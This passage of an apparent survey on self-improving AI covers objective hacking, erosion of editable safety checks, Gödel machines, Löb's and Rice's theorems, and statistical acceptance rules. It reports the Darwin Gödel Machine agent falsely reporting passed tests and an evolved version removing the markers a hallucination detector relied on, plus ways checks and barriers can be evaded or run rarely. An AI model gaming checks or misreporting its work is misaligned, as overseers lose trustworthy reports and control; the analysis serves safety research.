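A transfer experiment gives stronger evidence that the system became better at improving agents. The team took agents that had evolved on these two tasks, froze their meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The graders reached a median accuracy of 0.630, while those made by the original meta agent stayed at 0.0. The gain was 0.620 when the team transferred only the meta agent and 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent. The useful part was therefore the meta agent, the program that makes the changes, even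 on a subject it had not evolved on.

Zhang and colleagues write that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. After another 200 rounds of free evolution, the transferred agents scored 0.640 on mathematics grading, compared with 0.610 for a fresh start, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team also compared methods by number of rounds, but an evolved agent may use more computing per round than its ancestors.

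In a preliminary experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. It averaged 0.491 over the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. These differences were not significant either.

### Three programs that passed the test and missed the point

Systems that evolve under a test are prone to objective hacking. An early case comes from Lenat's Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko could be very effective. In 1981 it designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, that won the national championship of the war game Traveller.

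Eurisko stored each concept and heuristic as a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a rating of up to 1,000, and the My Creator slot named the person or heuristic responsible for the entry. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts that Lenat once noticed the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising, although the heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in their My Creator slots, so Eurisko credited it with what other heuristics had found.

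Eurisko's heuristics could edit the records that the program used to judge them, as well as much of the rest of the program. Lenat explains in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that he made even the control code editable so that Eurisko could improve it. He reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

In the second case, the programs could not edit the test. Charles Ofria, a researcher working with Avida, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues report that copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

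Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the normal environment. This required no intention to deceive. Mutations had produced many programs, and the test removed the fast-copying ones unless they happened to stop on those inputs.

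He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now used the random inputs to vary whether they did the calculations that sped them up. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow when tested. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so passing once was enough until the next mutation. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

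The third case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history, it sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text. It might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. The team ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix the problem.

They scored each agent on three tasks, giving up to one point per task for avoiding these hallucinations and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.0. To detect hallucinations, the team looked for markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The team hid the checking code from the agents.

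Version 96 scored 1.67 without tampering with the test. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the model's output. Version 114 scored 2.0 after only two edits to the original agent. One of the edits removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying problem remained.

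The edit looked harmless, and a programmer could have made it for good reasons. It replaced the markers with a tidier data format, and a code comment described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking code made objective hacking less common but did not prevent it.

### Why limits in editable code tend to weaken

These cases support the more general argument that selection can weaken any limit that sits in code the system can change. Suppose a coding agent can edit the check that stops it from deleting files. Some edits will weaken the check, whether by accident or not. If the check sometimes prevents the agent from finishing a task, versions with a weaker check will tend to score higher. The system builds on high-scoring versions more often, so the weaker check spreads.

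Even a small reproductive advantage is enough for versions without a check to become the majority if the process runs for long enough. If one version in 1,000 has no check, and such versions leave 1% more descendants in each generation, they will make up half the population after about 694 generations. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 73. This calculation ignores luck, which can eliminate a rare version early on, and new edits that remove the check from other versions.

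Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this argument. Researchers used the Aevol platform to evolve organisms that released a substance that helped their neighbours. Releasing it put an organism at a disadvantage, which the researchers kept small at first and then increased. Most populations quickly lost all the genes for it. Selection can also remove the ability to evolve. When researchers let programs evolve their own mutation rate, mutation stopped, because most mutations are harmful and programs that mutated less did better in the short run. Without mutation, the programs could no longer adapt.

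A test is exposed in the same way if the programs it scores can access it. In one experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, each program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted those files when it ran, and it and all the others in its generation then received perfect scores.

An editable limit will not necessarily disappear. In Aevol, some populations kept genes whose activity reduced an organism's fitness every time the researchers repeated the experiment. These genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to survive, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. A limit in an AI agent might last for a similar reason if the agent could not work without the code that contains it.

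Selection can preserve a limit, or even create one, if the score rewards it. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit all of their own code, but the system rejected those that lost the ability to edit, so the archive never filled up with them. DGM-Hyperagents developed a safeguard when it was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. It added code that detected this bias, and accuracy rose to 63%. But selection doesn't protect a safety check that lowers the score. Even a check that doesn't affect the score may gradually disappear, because the system doesn't reject versions in which an edit has broken it.

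### What a fixed part would need

In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system cannot be modified and can evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. This partly answers the argument, since selection cannot weaken something that never varies. But the three cases show that making the evaluator unmodifiable is not enough.

Version 114 could not edit or see the code that checked for hallucinations, but it got past the check because the check relied on markers produced by the agent's own logging code. An unmodifiable evaluator therefore also needs evidence that the system cannot alter. For example, the software that runs the tools could keep its own log outside the agent's files, and the evaluator could compare the tool calls the model described with those that took place. Eurisko similarly needed a record that its heuristics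 could not change, showing who had created each concept.

Ofria's organisms could not alter the test or its measurements, but they behaved differently when tested. His final solution, which worked, was a fixed mechanism that monitored the organisms in their normal environment and removed any that broke the rule. Zhang and colleagues propose something very close to this. But copying rate is a single number that a simulator can measure exactly, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether a coding agent's work is honest or harmless.

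A system can also make a limit ineffective without deleting it. Peter Krcah evolved simulated swimming creatures whose body parts could shrink or move but never disappear. One creature had a large block that got in the way of its swimming. Over many generations, the block shrank to the smallest size allowed and moved to where it interfered least. Similarly, an agent that cannot delete a safety check but can decide how often to run it could make the check ineffective by rarely running it.

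People also have to be able to correct the fixed part. Ofria's first two tests failed, and he could fix them only because he noticed that copying rates were rising. Lenat likewise happened to notice a Worth value that kept rising. Failures with less obvious symptoms may never have been noticed. The published cases also don't show how common the problem is, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions of surprising results. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues recommend human oversight and varied tests that people replace from time to time. They warn that keeping the final test tasks secret does not prevent a system from gaming the tasks it trains on.

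The barrier around the fixed part also has to work. Tierra's organisms ran on a simulated computer that existed only to run them, but a coding agent has a command line on an ordinary operating system, and its language model has learned a good deal about how such systems work. File permissions, containers and network rules keep the agent away from the evaluator, and people can configure any of these wrongly.

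## Accepting only changes that are proved safe

Ofria's organisms got past his tests because a test covers only the situations it includes. A mathematical proof can cover every situation. For example, we can prove that doubling any whole number gives an even number without trying them all. If a system had to prove that a change was good before making it, a version that behaved well only during testing should not get through.

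### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine requires a proof before it changes any part of its own code. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines*, but nobody has built a full version.

The machine has a single life, divided into time steps. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the environment and can use any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. "Worth making" refers to a utility function that the designers supply, typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

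*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*],

where *s* is the machine's internal state, including its software, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r*(*t*) is the reward at the current step *t*, *T* is the last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements that the machine accepts without proof. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

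| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of the computer changes its memory | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Reward | What inputs and actions are worth or cost | The total rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11 |
| Environment | How the outside world may respond | The responses follow one of a known set of probability distributions |
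| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text | The standard rules of probability |
| Initial state | What is in memory at the start, including the program itself | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula above |

The machine can therefore reason about its own code, including the proof searcher. A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

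The searcher builds proofs with six instructions. For example, one adds an axiom to the current proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No other instruction can alter a proof, so a proof can't contain an invalid step. The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which generate proofs, rather than trying proofs one by one. It gives each technique *w* a probability *P*(*w*) that is higher for shorter programs. In phase *i* it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × *P*(*w*) steps, so a technique's allowance doubles with each phase. In phase 10, a technique with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a single step.

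Before a rewrite can take over, the machine has to prove a *target theorem* about it:

*u*(switch on at time *t*₁) > *u*(switch off at time *t*₁).

If the switch is on, the rewrite takes control at *t*₁; otherwise, the present program keeps searching. Once the machine has a proof, it turns the switch on, and the rewrite may then replace all the software, including the proof searcher. Only the hardware and what it controls, such as the clock, stay fixed.

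Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal" because the value of leaving the switch off includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would raise its expected lifetime reward from 100 to 105, but with another week of searching it would find one that raises it to 120. Waiting is then worth nearly 120, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. The utility of a rewrite also depends on everything the new version will do, including its own rewrites, so a single proof has to account for all those later rewrites.

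Although the machine is called "globally optimal", it may not become the best possible program, and it may never find a rewrite that it can prove useful. The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber shows that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof technique would need on its own, but that factor is about 1/*P*(*w*). If the programming language has ten instructions and the technique is 30 instructions long, the factor is 10³⁰.

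### What the proof takes for granted

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from the axioms, so a machine with a false axiom can validly prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement. Suppose a boiler controller has an axiom that its pressure sensor is always accurate. It can then prove that no longer reading the backup sensor would save time and do no harm. If the main sensor later sticks at a low reading, the boiler may burst.

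Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other. Consistency is too weak a condition, because the axiom about the sensor may be consistent with the rest and still be false. Inconsistent axioms would be worse, since anything can be proved from a contradiction, including the target theorem for every possible rewrite.

More careful axioms reduce the problem but can't remove it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about goals in the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, and that even a machine that only looks for correlations between its actions and its observations has to assume its memory is reliable. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests a machine whose theorems hold only with a stated probability. But someone has to supply the error rates, and those can be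 wrong too.

The proof also takes the utility function as given. Schmidhuber notes that the machine could not switch to a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present function. This requirement keeps the goal from drifting, even if the goal was badly chosen. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by repeating a single pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, without breaking any rules, and after that no change requires a proof.

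Like selection, a proof requirement doesn't protect a safety check that adds nothing to the score (here, the utility function). The machine can remove the check once it can prove that the saved computing time would add more utility than making the change would lose. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine remove the check even if utility stays the same.

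### Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms and the right goal, the machine may be unable to prove things about its successors that seem obvious to its designers. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *S* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Prov(*A*) stand for "*A* has a proof in *S*". Then:

If *S* proves "Prov(*A*) → *A*", then *S* proves *A*.

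People who rely on *S* believe that if it proves a statement *A*, then *A* is true. By Löb's theorem, *S* can prove this implication only if it can also prove *A*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer. If *A* is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent *S* cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

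The proof uses a sentence *L* that means "if *L* has a proof in *S*, then *A*". Suppose that *S* proves "Prov(*A*) → *A*". If *L* has a proof, then *A* has one too, because *S* can combine *L* with the fact that *L* has a proof. By the supposition, *A* then holds. So if *L* has a proof, *A* holds, which is what *L* means. This whole argument can be carried out in *S*, so *S* proves *L*. Since *L* has a proof, *A* has one too, by the first step.

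To see why this matters for self-modification, imagine an agent called Parent that runs a boiler. It takes an action only after proving in *S* that the action is safe. Parent designs a replacement, Child, which works twice as fast and follows the same rule with the same *S*. Switching to Child is itself an action, so Parent first has to prove that everything Child does will be safe. The natural argument has three steps:

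1. Child takes an action only if *S* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *S* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore every action Child takes is safe.

Parent can establish step 1 by reading Child's code. It gets stuck at step 2 because, by Löb's theorem, *S* can prove this step for a given action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Parent would have to go through Child's actions one at a time, and it doesn't know what they will be. If it could predict them all, it would have little reason to build Child. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, compares Parent's position to that of the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. They didn't know which moves it would make, but they understood how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Parent needs a similar general belief about Child.

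The obstacle arises only when Parent's sole evidence that Child's actions are safe is that Child will have proved them safe. If Child could choose only from a list of 20 actions, Parent could check all 20 itself.

This can affect the Gödel machine even in a case that looks easy. Schmidhuber suggests it may be simple to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they lead to are really improvements, and the machine would need something like step 2 to prove this about all future rewrites. It might therefore miss an obvious speed-up. The optimality theorem would still hold, because it covers only the rewrites the machine makes.

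*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved *A*, the machine can't act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though the outcome of the check is already known. Designers could fix this by letting the machine act on "*A* has a proof" as well as on *A*. But the machine might prove that each of the statements *A*(1), *A*(2), *A*(3) and so on has a proof and still be unable to prove that they all hold. Parent's problem has this form, since it concerns everything Child will ever do.

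### Ways around the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor built the same way, like a pattern of tiles that continues indefinitely.

One of the paper's solutions uses a sequence of systems that starts with *S*₀. *S*₁ is *S*₀ plus an axiom stating that whatever *S*₀ proves is true, *S*₂ adds the same axiom about *S*₁, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent a system from proving that a weaker system's theorems are true, so a Parent that uses *S*₁₀₀ can approve a Child that uses *S*₉₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after 100 rewrites no weaker system is left in the sequence.

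Another solution, parametric polymorphism, replaces the level with an unspecified number κ. Its central axiom is roughly that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the system proves about κ is also true of κ − 1. Every generation can use the same axioms, so the levels don't run out. The LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent can always approve a successor of its own kind, and that it never learns anything about κ. But the agent's conclusions about its successors depend on a condition it can't check, so it can't trust them unconditionally.

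Some solutions create a new problem, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it doesn't need to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism and another method, the consistency waterfall, avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. It still lists concerns about whether agents can trust reasoning that happens elsewhere in the physical world, as with Weaver's assistant.

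*Vingean Reflection*, a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, and that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect this (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). Fallenstein and Soares consider proof-based agents the best formal model available, but think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They therefore do not aim to describe a system that anyone would build, but hope that their results will carry over to more realistic systems.

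Weaver gives up the step from "justified" to "true". He adds the term "assertible" to the formal system, where a statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system can infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but not the reverse. It can then prove that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. If Parent used such a system, its designers could let it act whenever it proves that safety is assertible, although it could never conclude from this that Child is safe. Reasoning from outside the system, Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the larger system never proves a false arithmetical statement and never proves that one is assertible.

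Other proposals weaken the agent's beliefs. The agents in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) do not always know whether they know something, which blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system of revisable estimates might be able to trust itself, because the theorem is about proofs and does not seem to apply to estimates.

Bounded self-modification can avoid this problem more simply. Suppose a separate proof checker, which no generation can rewrite, uses *S*₁ to examine every proposed successor, while all the agents reason in *S*₀. The checker can accept step 2 for each new Child, and it can do this any number of times because it never changes. The agents don't have to vouch for the checker because people do. But the agents can't improve the checker or move to a stronger logic without human help. Löb's theorem is therefore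 a much greater obstacle to open-ended self-evolution, in which the standard of proof may also change, than to bounded self-modification.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more common argument against proof comes from Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

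For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the word DELETE. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the original without showing its output and then outputs DELETE. The new program outputs the word only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

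Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides every case, but properties of a particular program may still be provable. The theorem applies equally to programs that never change, and engineers prove things about those all the time. It therefore doesn't justify the conclusion some people draw, that nobody can ever verify a self-modifying program because it could turn into anything.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this to acceptance rules. They call an automatic rule *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it never rejects one. They prove that no rule can be both for all programs. For any rule, there is a candidate that runs the rule on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. They also published a version of their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

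The same limit applies to a rule that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, when the list contains one, and to a rule that uses random numbers and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the rule from the system that proposes changes makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover a rule under which a person decides, because a person is not a fixed procedure of the kind they describe.

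Either guarantee is easy to get alone, since a rule that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. The Gödel machine uses a more useful sound rule, which accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof. Moser and colleagues show that such a rule misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new version is better also requires proving that the old version fails, perhaps because it runs forever, and for some programs no such proof exists. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and says that the machine ignores improvements it can't prove.

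Designers can also restrict the programs, or the question asked about them, until a checker can decide every case. If each proposed program has a time limit and the list of them is finite, a checker can run them all. The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it would have to run the checker, which takes longer than the candidate's time limit.

But the checker then guarantees only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct an example with ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task quickly but stops solving one of the others. After five accepted updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

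### A checker that refuses a harmless change

Suppose a boiler controller reads a number *x* between 0 and 20 from a dial and uses a formula to set the pressure, which must never go above 10 bar. The controller may rewrite the formula, but only in a small language that allows basic arithmetic and min, which picks the smaller of two numbers. The language has no loops, so every program finishes. A checker works out the lowest and highest possible values for each line and accepts the program only if the pressure can't exceed 10 bar.

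| Formula | Range the checker finds for the pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pressure = min(*x*, 10), the current version | 0 to 10 | Accept |
| pressure = 0.9 × min(*x*, 10) | 0 to 9 | Accept |
| pressure = *x* | 0 to 20 | Refuse |
| half = *x* / 2, then pressure = *x* − half | −10 to 20 | Refuse |
| pressure = *x* / 2 | 0 to 10 | Accept |

The checker correctly rejects the third formula, which could burst the boiler. It also rejects the fourth, which is harmless because it always gives half of *x*. The checker looks at each range separately, so it allows for the impossible case in which *x* is 20 and half is 0. It accepts the last formula, which does the same thing as the fourth. A rejected change may therefore only need to be rewritten in a form that the checker can verify. In a language this small, a more thorough checker could also get every case right. Rice's theorem doesn't rule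 this out, because it applies to languages that can express any computation.

### When the useful part can't be proved

The checker proves that the second formula is safe, but not that it is better than the first. This distinction matters for the common objection that nobody can prove that useful changes to learned systems are beneficial. For example, no formula defines a good summary of a news article, so nobody can prove that new weights will produce better summaries.

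The objection is largely correct about benefit, and it applies directly to the Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that working systems have replaced such proofs with statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmarks, and Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe their coding agent in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* as only an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

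An acceptance rule can require a proof of safety but only test results for benefit, though. Suppose a neural network suggests a pressure *x*, and a short program outside the network sends min(*x*, 10) to the boiler. The proof that the pressure sent stays at or below 10 holds for any number the network could suggest, so engineers can retrain the network repeatedly without a new proof. They must still ensure that the network has no other way to control the boiler and that no update can change the program.

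This works for limits that people can state precisely in terms of a system's outputs. It doesn't stop the network from choosing a bad pressure below 10, such as one so low that the heating fails. It also helps little with requirements like honesty, which nobody has defined formally enough for a checker to use.

### What cheaper proofs change

Language models now write long proofs in languages such as Lean, so an objection to the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber answered in 2006 is out of date. Critics had said the machine was impractical because AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help. Language models can also propose a change to a program along with a proof that the change preserves a required property. A small, much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

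In terms of Schmidhuber's design, a language model provides much better values of *P*(*w*). As an illustration, if it raised the probability of a useful proof technique from 10⁻³⁰ to one in 1,000, the search would take about 10²⁷ times fewer steps. A method that was hopeless with blind search could therefore become practical.

Requiring a new proof for every version of a program would take a great deal of work if people had to write them all, but it becomes more realistic as proofs get easier to produce. Refusing a harmless change also does less harm, since a model can keep rewriting the change until it passes. But a model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find a bug in the checker or a gap in the specification, so both need to be more reliable than when people submitted a few proofs a year.

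Löb, Rice, and Moser and colleagues identified limits on which proofs and checkers can exist, and these limits remain however easy it becomes to find proofs. Finding proofs more easily also does not make their axioms true. A model may prove in seconds that a controller never requests more than 10 bar, but engineers still have to find out whether the boiler can withstand 10 bar and whether the valve responds correctly to the controller's commands.

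## Accepting changes on test results

Most useful changes can only be tested, and a test score depends partly on luck. The bug-repairing agent described earlier fixed 120 of 200 recorded bugs, and its edited version fixed 131. Suppose the new version fixed 26 bugs that the old one missed, and missed 15 that the old one fixed. If the two were equally good, each of these 41 bugs was as likely to be fixed by one version as by the other, and chance alone would give the new version a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. An agent that tests ten worthless edits therefore has almost an even chance of finding at least one that looks this good.

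In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured how often such edits are accepted. They let language-model agents edit their own harnesses for 30 rounds under a "greedy" rule, which keeps any change that scores higher than the current version. They then checked the accepted changes on 300 tasks not used in those decisions and found that, on average, 45.59% had brought no improvement or had made the agent worse.

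### How large a gain is convincing

A better rule is to accept only gains large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) develops such a rule for agents whose harness changes while their weights and final evaluator stay fixed. The agent may rewrite its own internal checks, but not the evaluator that decides the result.

In each round, the system prepares up to *K* candidates. Only then does it draw *m* new tasks at random and run the current version and every candidate on them. Each result gets a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (complete failure). For a candidate *H*′ and the current version *H*, the quantity of interest is

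Δ = *R*(*H*′) − *R*(*H*),

where *R* is the expected loss on a mixture of all the kinds of task the system has met so far. A negative Δ means that the candidate is better. Nobody can observe Δ directly, so the system uses Δ̂, the average difference in loss on the *m* tasks.

The derivation has three steps:

1. The difference on a single task lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, the chance that Δ̂ flatters the candidate by *t* or more is at most e^(−*mt*²/2).
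2. A run of *T* rounds involves at most *KT* comparisons, so the chance that any of them is this misleading is at most *KT* × e^(−*mt*²/2).
3. Setting this equal to *δ*, the failure probability that the designers will accept for the whole run, and solving for *t* gives the margin:

*t* = √(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*) / *m*).

The system accepts a candidate only if Δ̂ + *t* is below zero, so the measured loss must fall by more than the margin. This ensures that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every change accepted during the run actually improves *R*.

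### What a long run costs

Suppose the system tests ten candidates in each of 1,000 rounds, and its designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then *KT*/*δ* is 1,000,000, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. For a margin of 0.05, the system must use 2 × 13.8 / 0.05², or about 11,050, tasks per round.

| Rounds | Fresh tasks per round | Fresh tasks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 11,050 | About 11 million |
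| 1,000,000 | About 16,580 | About 16.6 billion |

A run that is 1,000 times longer needs only 50% more tasks per round, because the chance of a misleading result falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. A few thousand extra tasks therefore offset the added risk from making many more comparisons. But every round needs new tasks, so the total number of tasks grows slightly faster than the number of rounds.

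The system also has to run 11 versions on each task, or about 122,000 runs per round. At ten cents a run, 1,000 rounds would cost about $12 million. Repeating tasks doesn't reduce the number of new ones needed. Wei and colleagues point out that repetition reduces the noise in each result without adding independent tasks.

Smaller improvements take many more tasks to confirm. With a margin of 0.05, the system would almost always reject a candidate that truly lowers the loss by 0.02. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 69,000 tasks per round. With only the 200 recorded bugs, the margin would be 0.37, and the edited agent would have to repair at least 75 more bugs than the old one, instead of 11.

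### Small losses that add up

The rule guarantees an improvement only on average, so a change that passes can still make the system worse at one kind of task. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task, and a change lowers the loss by 0.10 on nine of them and raises it by 0.30 on the tenth. The average loss falls by 0.06, so the change would probably pass, even if the tenth kind consists of safety checks.

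Wei and colleagues therefore give a separate bound on how much an agent can forget. Let *R*ₛ be the loss on the kind of task the system met in round *s*, and let *ε*ᵤ be the increase in this loss that the designers permit in a later round *u*. Then

*R*ₛ(*H*ₖ) − *R*ₛ(*H*ₛ) ≤ *ε*ₛ₊₁ + *ε*ₛ₊₂ + … + *ε*ₖ.

Even if the loss is allowed to rise by only 0.001 per round, it can rise by 1 over 1,000 rounds, which is its whole range. An agent that handled these tasks perfectly could end up failing all of them without ever exceeding the per-round limit. It may do much better in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

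A smaller allowance takes many tasks to check. To keep the total below 0.05 over 1,000 rounds, each round could add at most 0.00005. Confirming this with the margin above would take about 11 billion tasks per round. Even if the two versions gave identical results on every task, a test designed for that case would need about 276,000 tasks.

It takes fewer resources to keep the version from round *s* and compare every candidate with it directly. If the system accepts a candidate only if it can show that the candidate is at most 0.1 worse than the saved version, the total loss stays within 0.1 as long as those tests are valid, however many rounds there are. The designers still need a supply of new tasks of the same kind as the old ones.

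Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, weigh gains on tasks that the agent used to fail against changes on tasks that it used to solve:

overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*) × *d*.

*L* is what the improvement on failed tasks adds to the average score over all tasks, *Z* is the share of attempts that fail, and *d* is the average size of the change on successful tasks. If *Z* is 0.4, *L* is 0.08 and *d* is 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.08 − (1 − 0.4) × 0.05 = 0.05. The rule accepts a change only if the gain stays above zero after subtracting possible measurement errors. These guaranteed gains add up over the rounds if the kinds of task and the scoring stay the same and the system collects new reference data after each accepted change.

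This caution limits how much improvement the rule can confirm, because the formula counts every change on a successful task as a loss, even if the change was an improvement. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, with *d* at 0.05 and a total measurement error of 0.03, the rule can't confirm any improvement once the average score reaches 1 − 0.045 − 0.03 = 0.925. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can confirm improvements at higher scores. But the remaining gains shrink as the score approaches its maximum, and confirming them can take more testing.

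### Rules that tolerate some mistakes

The margin in Wei and colleagues' rule protects against even one wrong acceptance in the whole run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also control risk over the whole run in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate of improvement, and describe a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the resources needed for checking.

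This trade-off can be severe, as Gao and colleagues found when they tested two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, SGM, with 200 validation tasks. One version never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Wei and colleagues' formula may explain why, since it gives a margin of 0.25 for 200 tasks, one candidate in each of 30 rounds and a 5% failure probability.

Gao and colleagues propose a more permissive method, TRUST, which limits the expected *proportion* of accepted changes that do serious harm. In their main experiments, they set this limit at 30% and counted a change as seriously harmful if it lowered the score by at least ten percentage points.

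TRUST works like a series of bets that a change is not seriously harmful. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each task. If it bets half, the stake grows by 61% when only the new version solves the task, grows by 6% when both succeed or both fail, and halves when only the old version solves it. With the default settings, the first change is accepted only if the stake reaches 100. If the change is seriously harmful, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100.

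Each accepted change lets TRUST take more risk on the next one, because one bad change is a smaller proportion of ten accepted changes than of two. Before each candidate is tested, a language model decides how much of the remaining risk allowance to use on it. The guarantee holds even if the model judges the candidates badly.

The table gives averages over two language models and three benchmarks, with five runs of each combination. PACE, another statistical method, controls the risk separately in each round.

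| Rule | What it limits | Final gain, in percentage points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | The chance of a wrong acceptance in a single round | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | The chance of any wrong acceptance in the run | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM, Bernstein version | The chance of any wrong acceptance in the run | 0 | None accepted |
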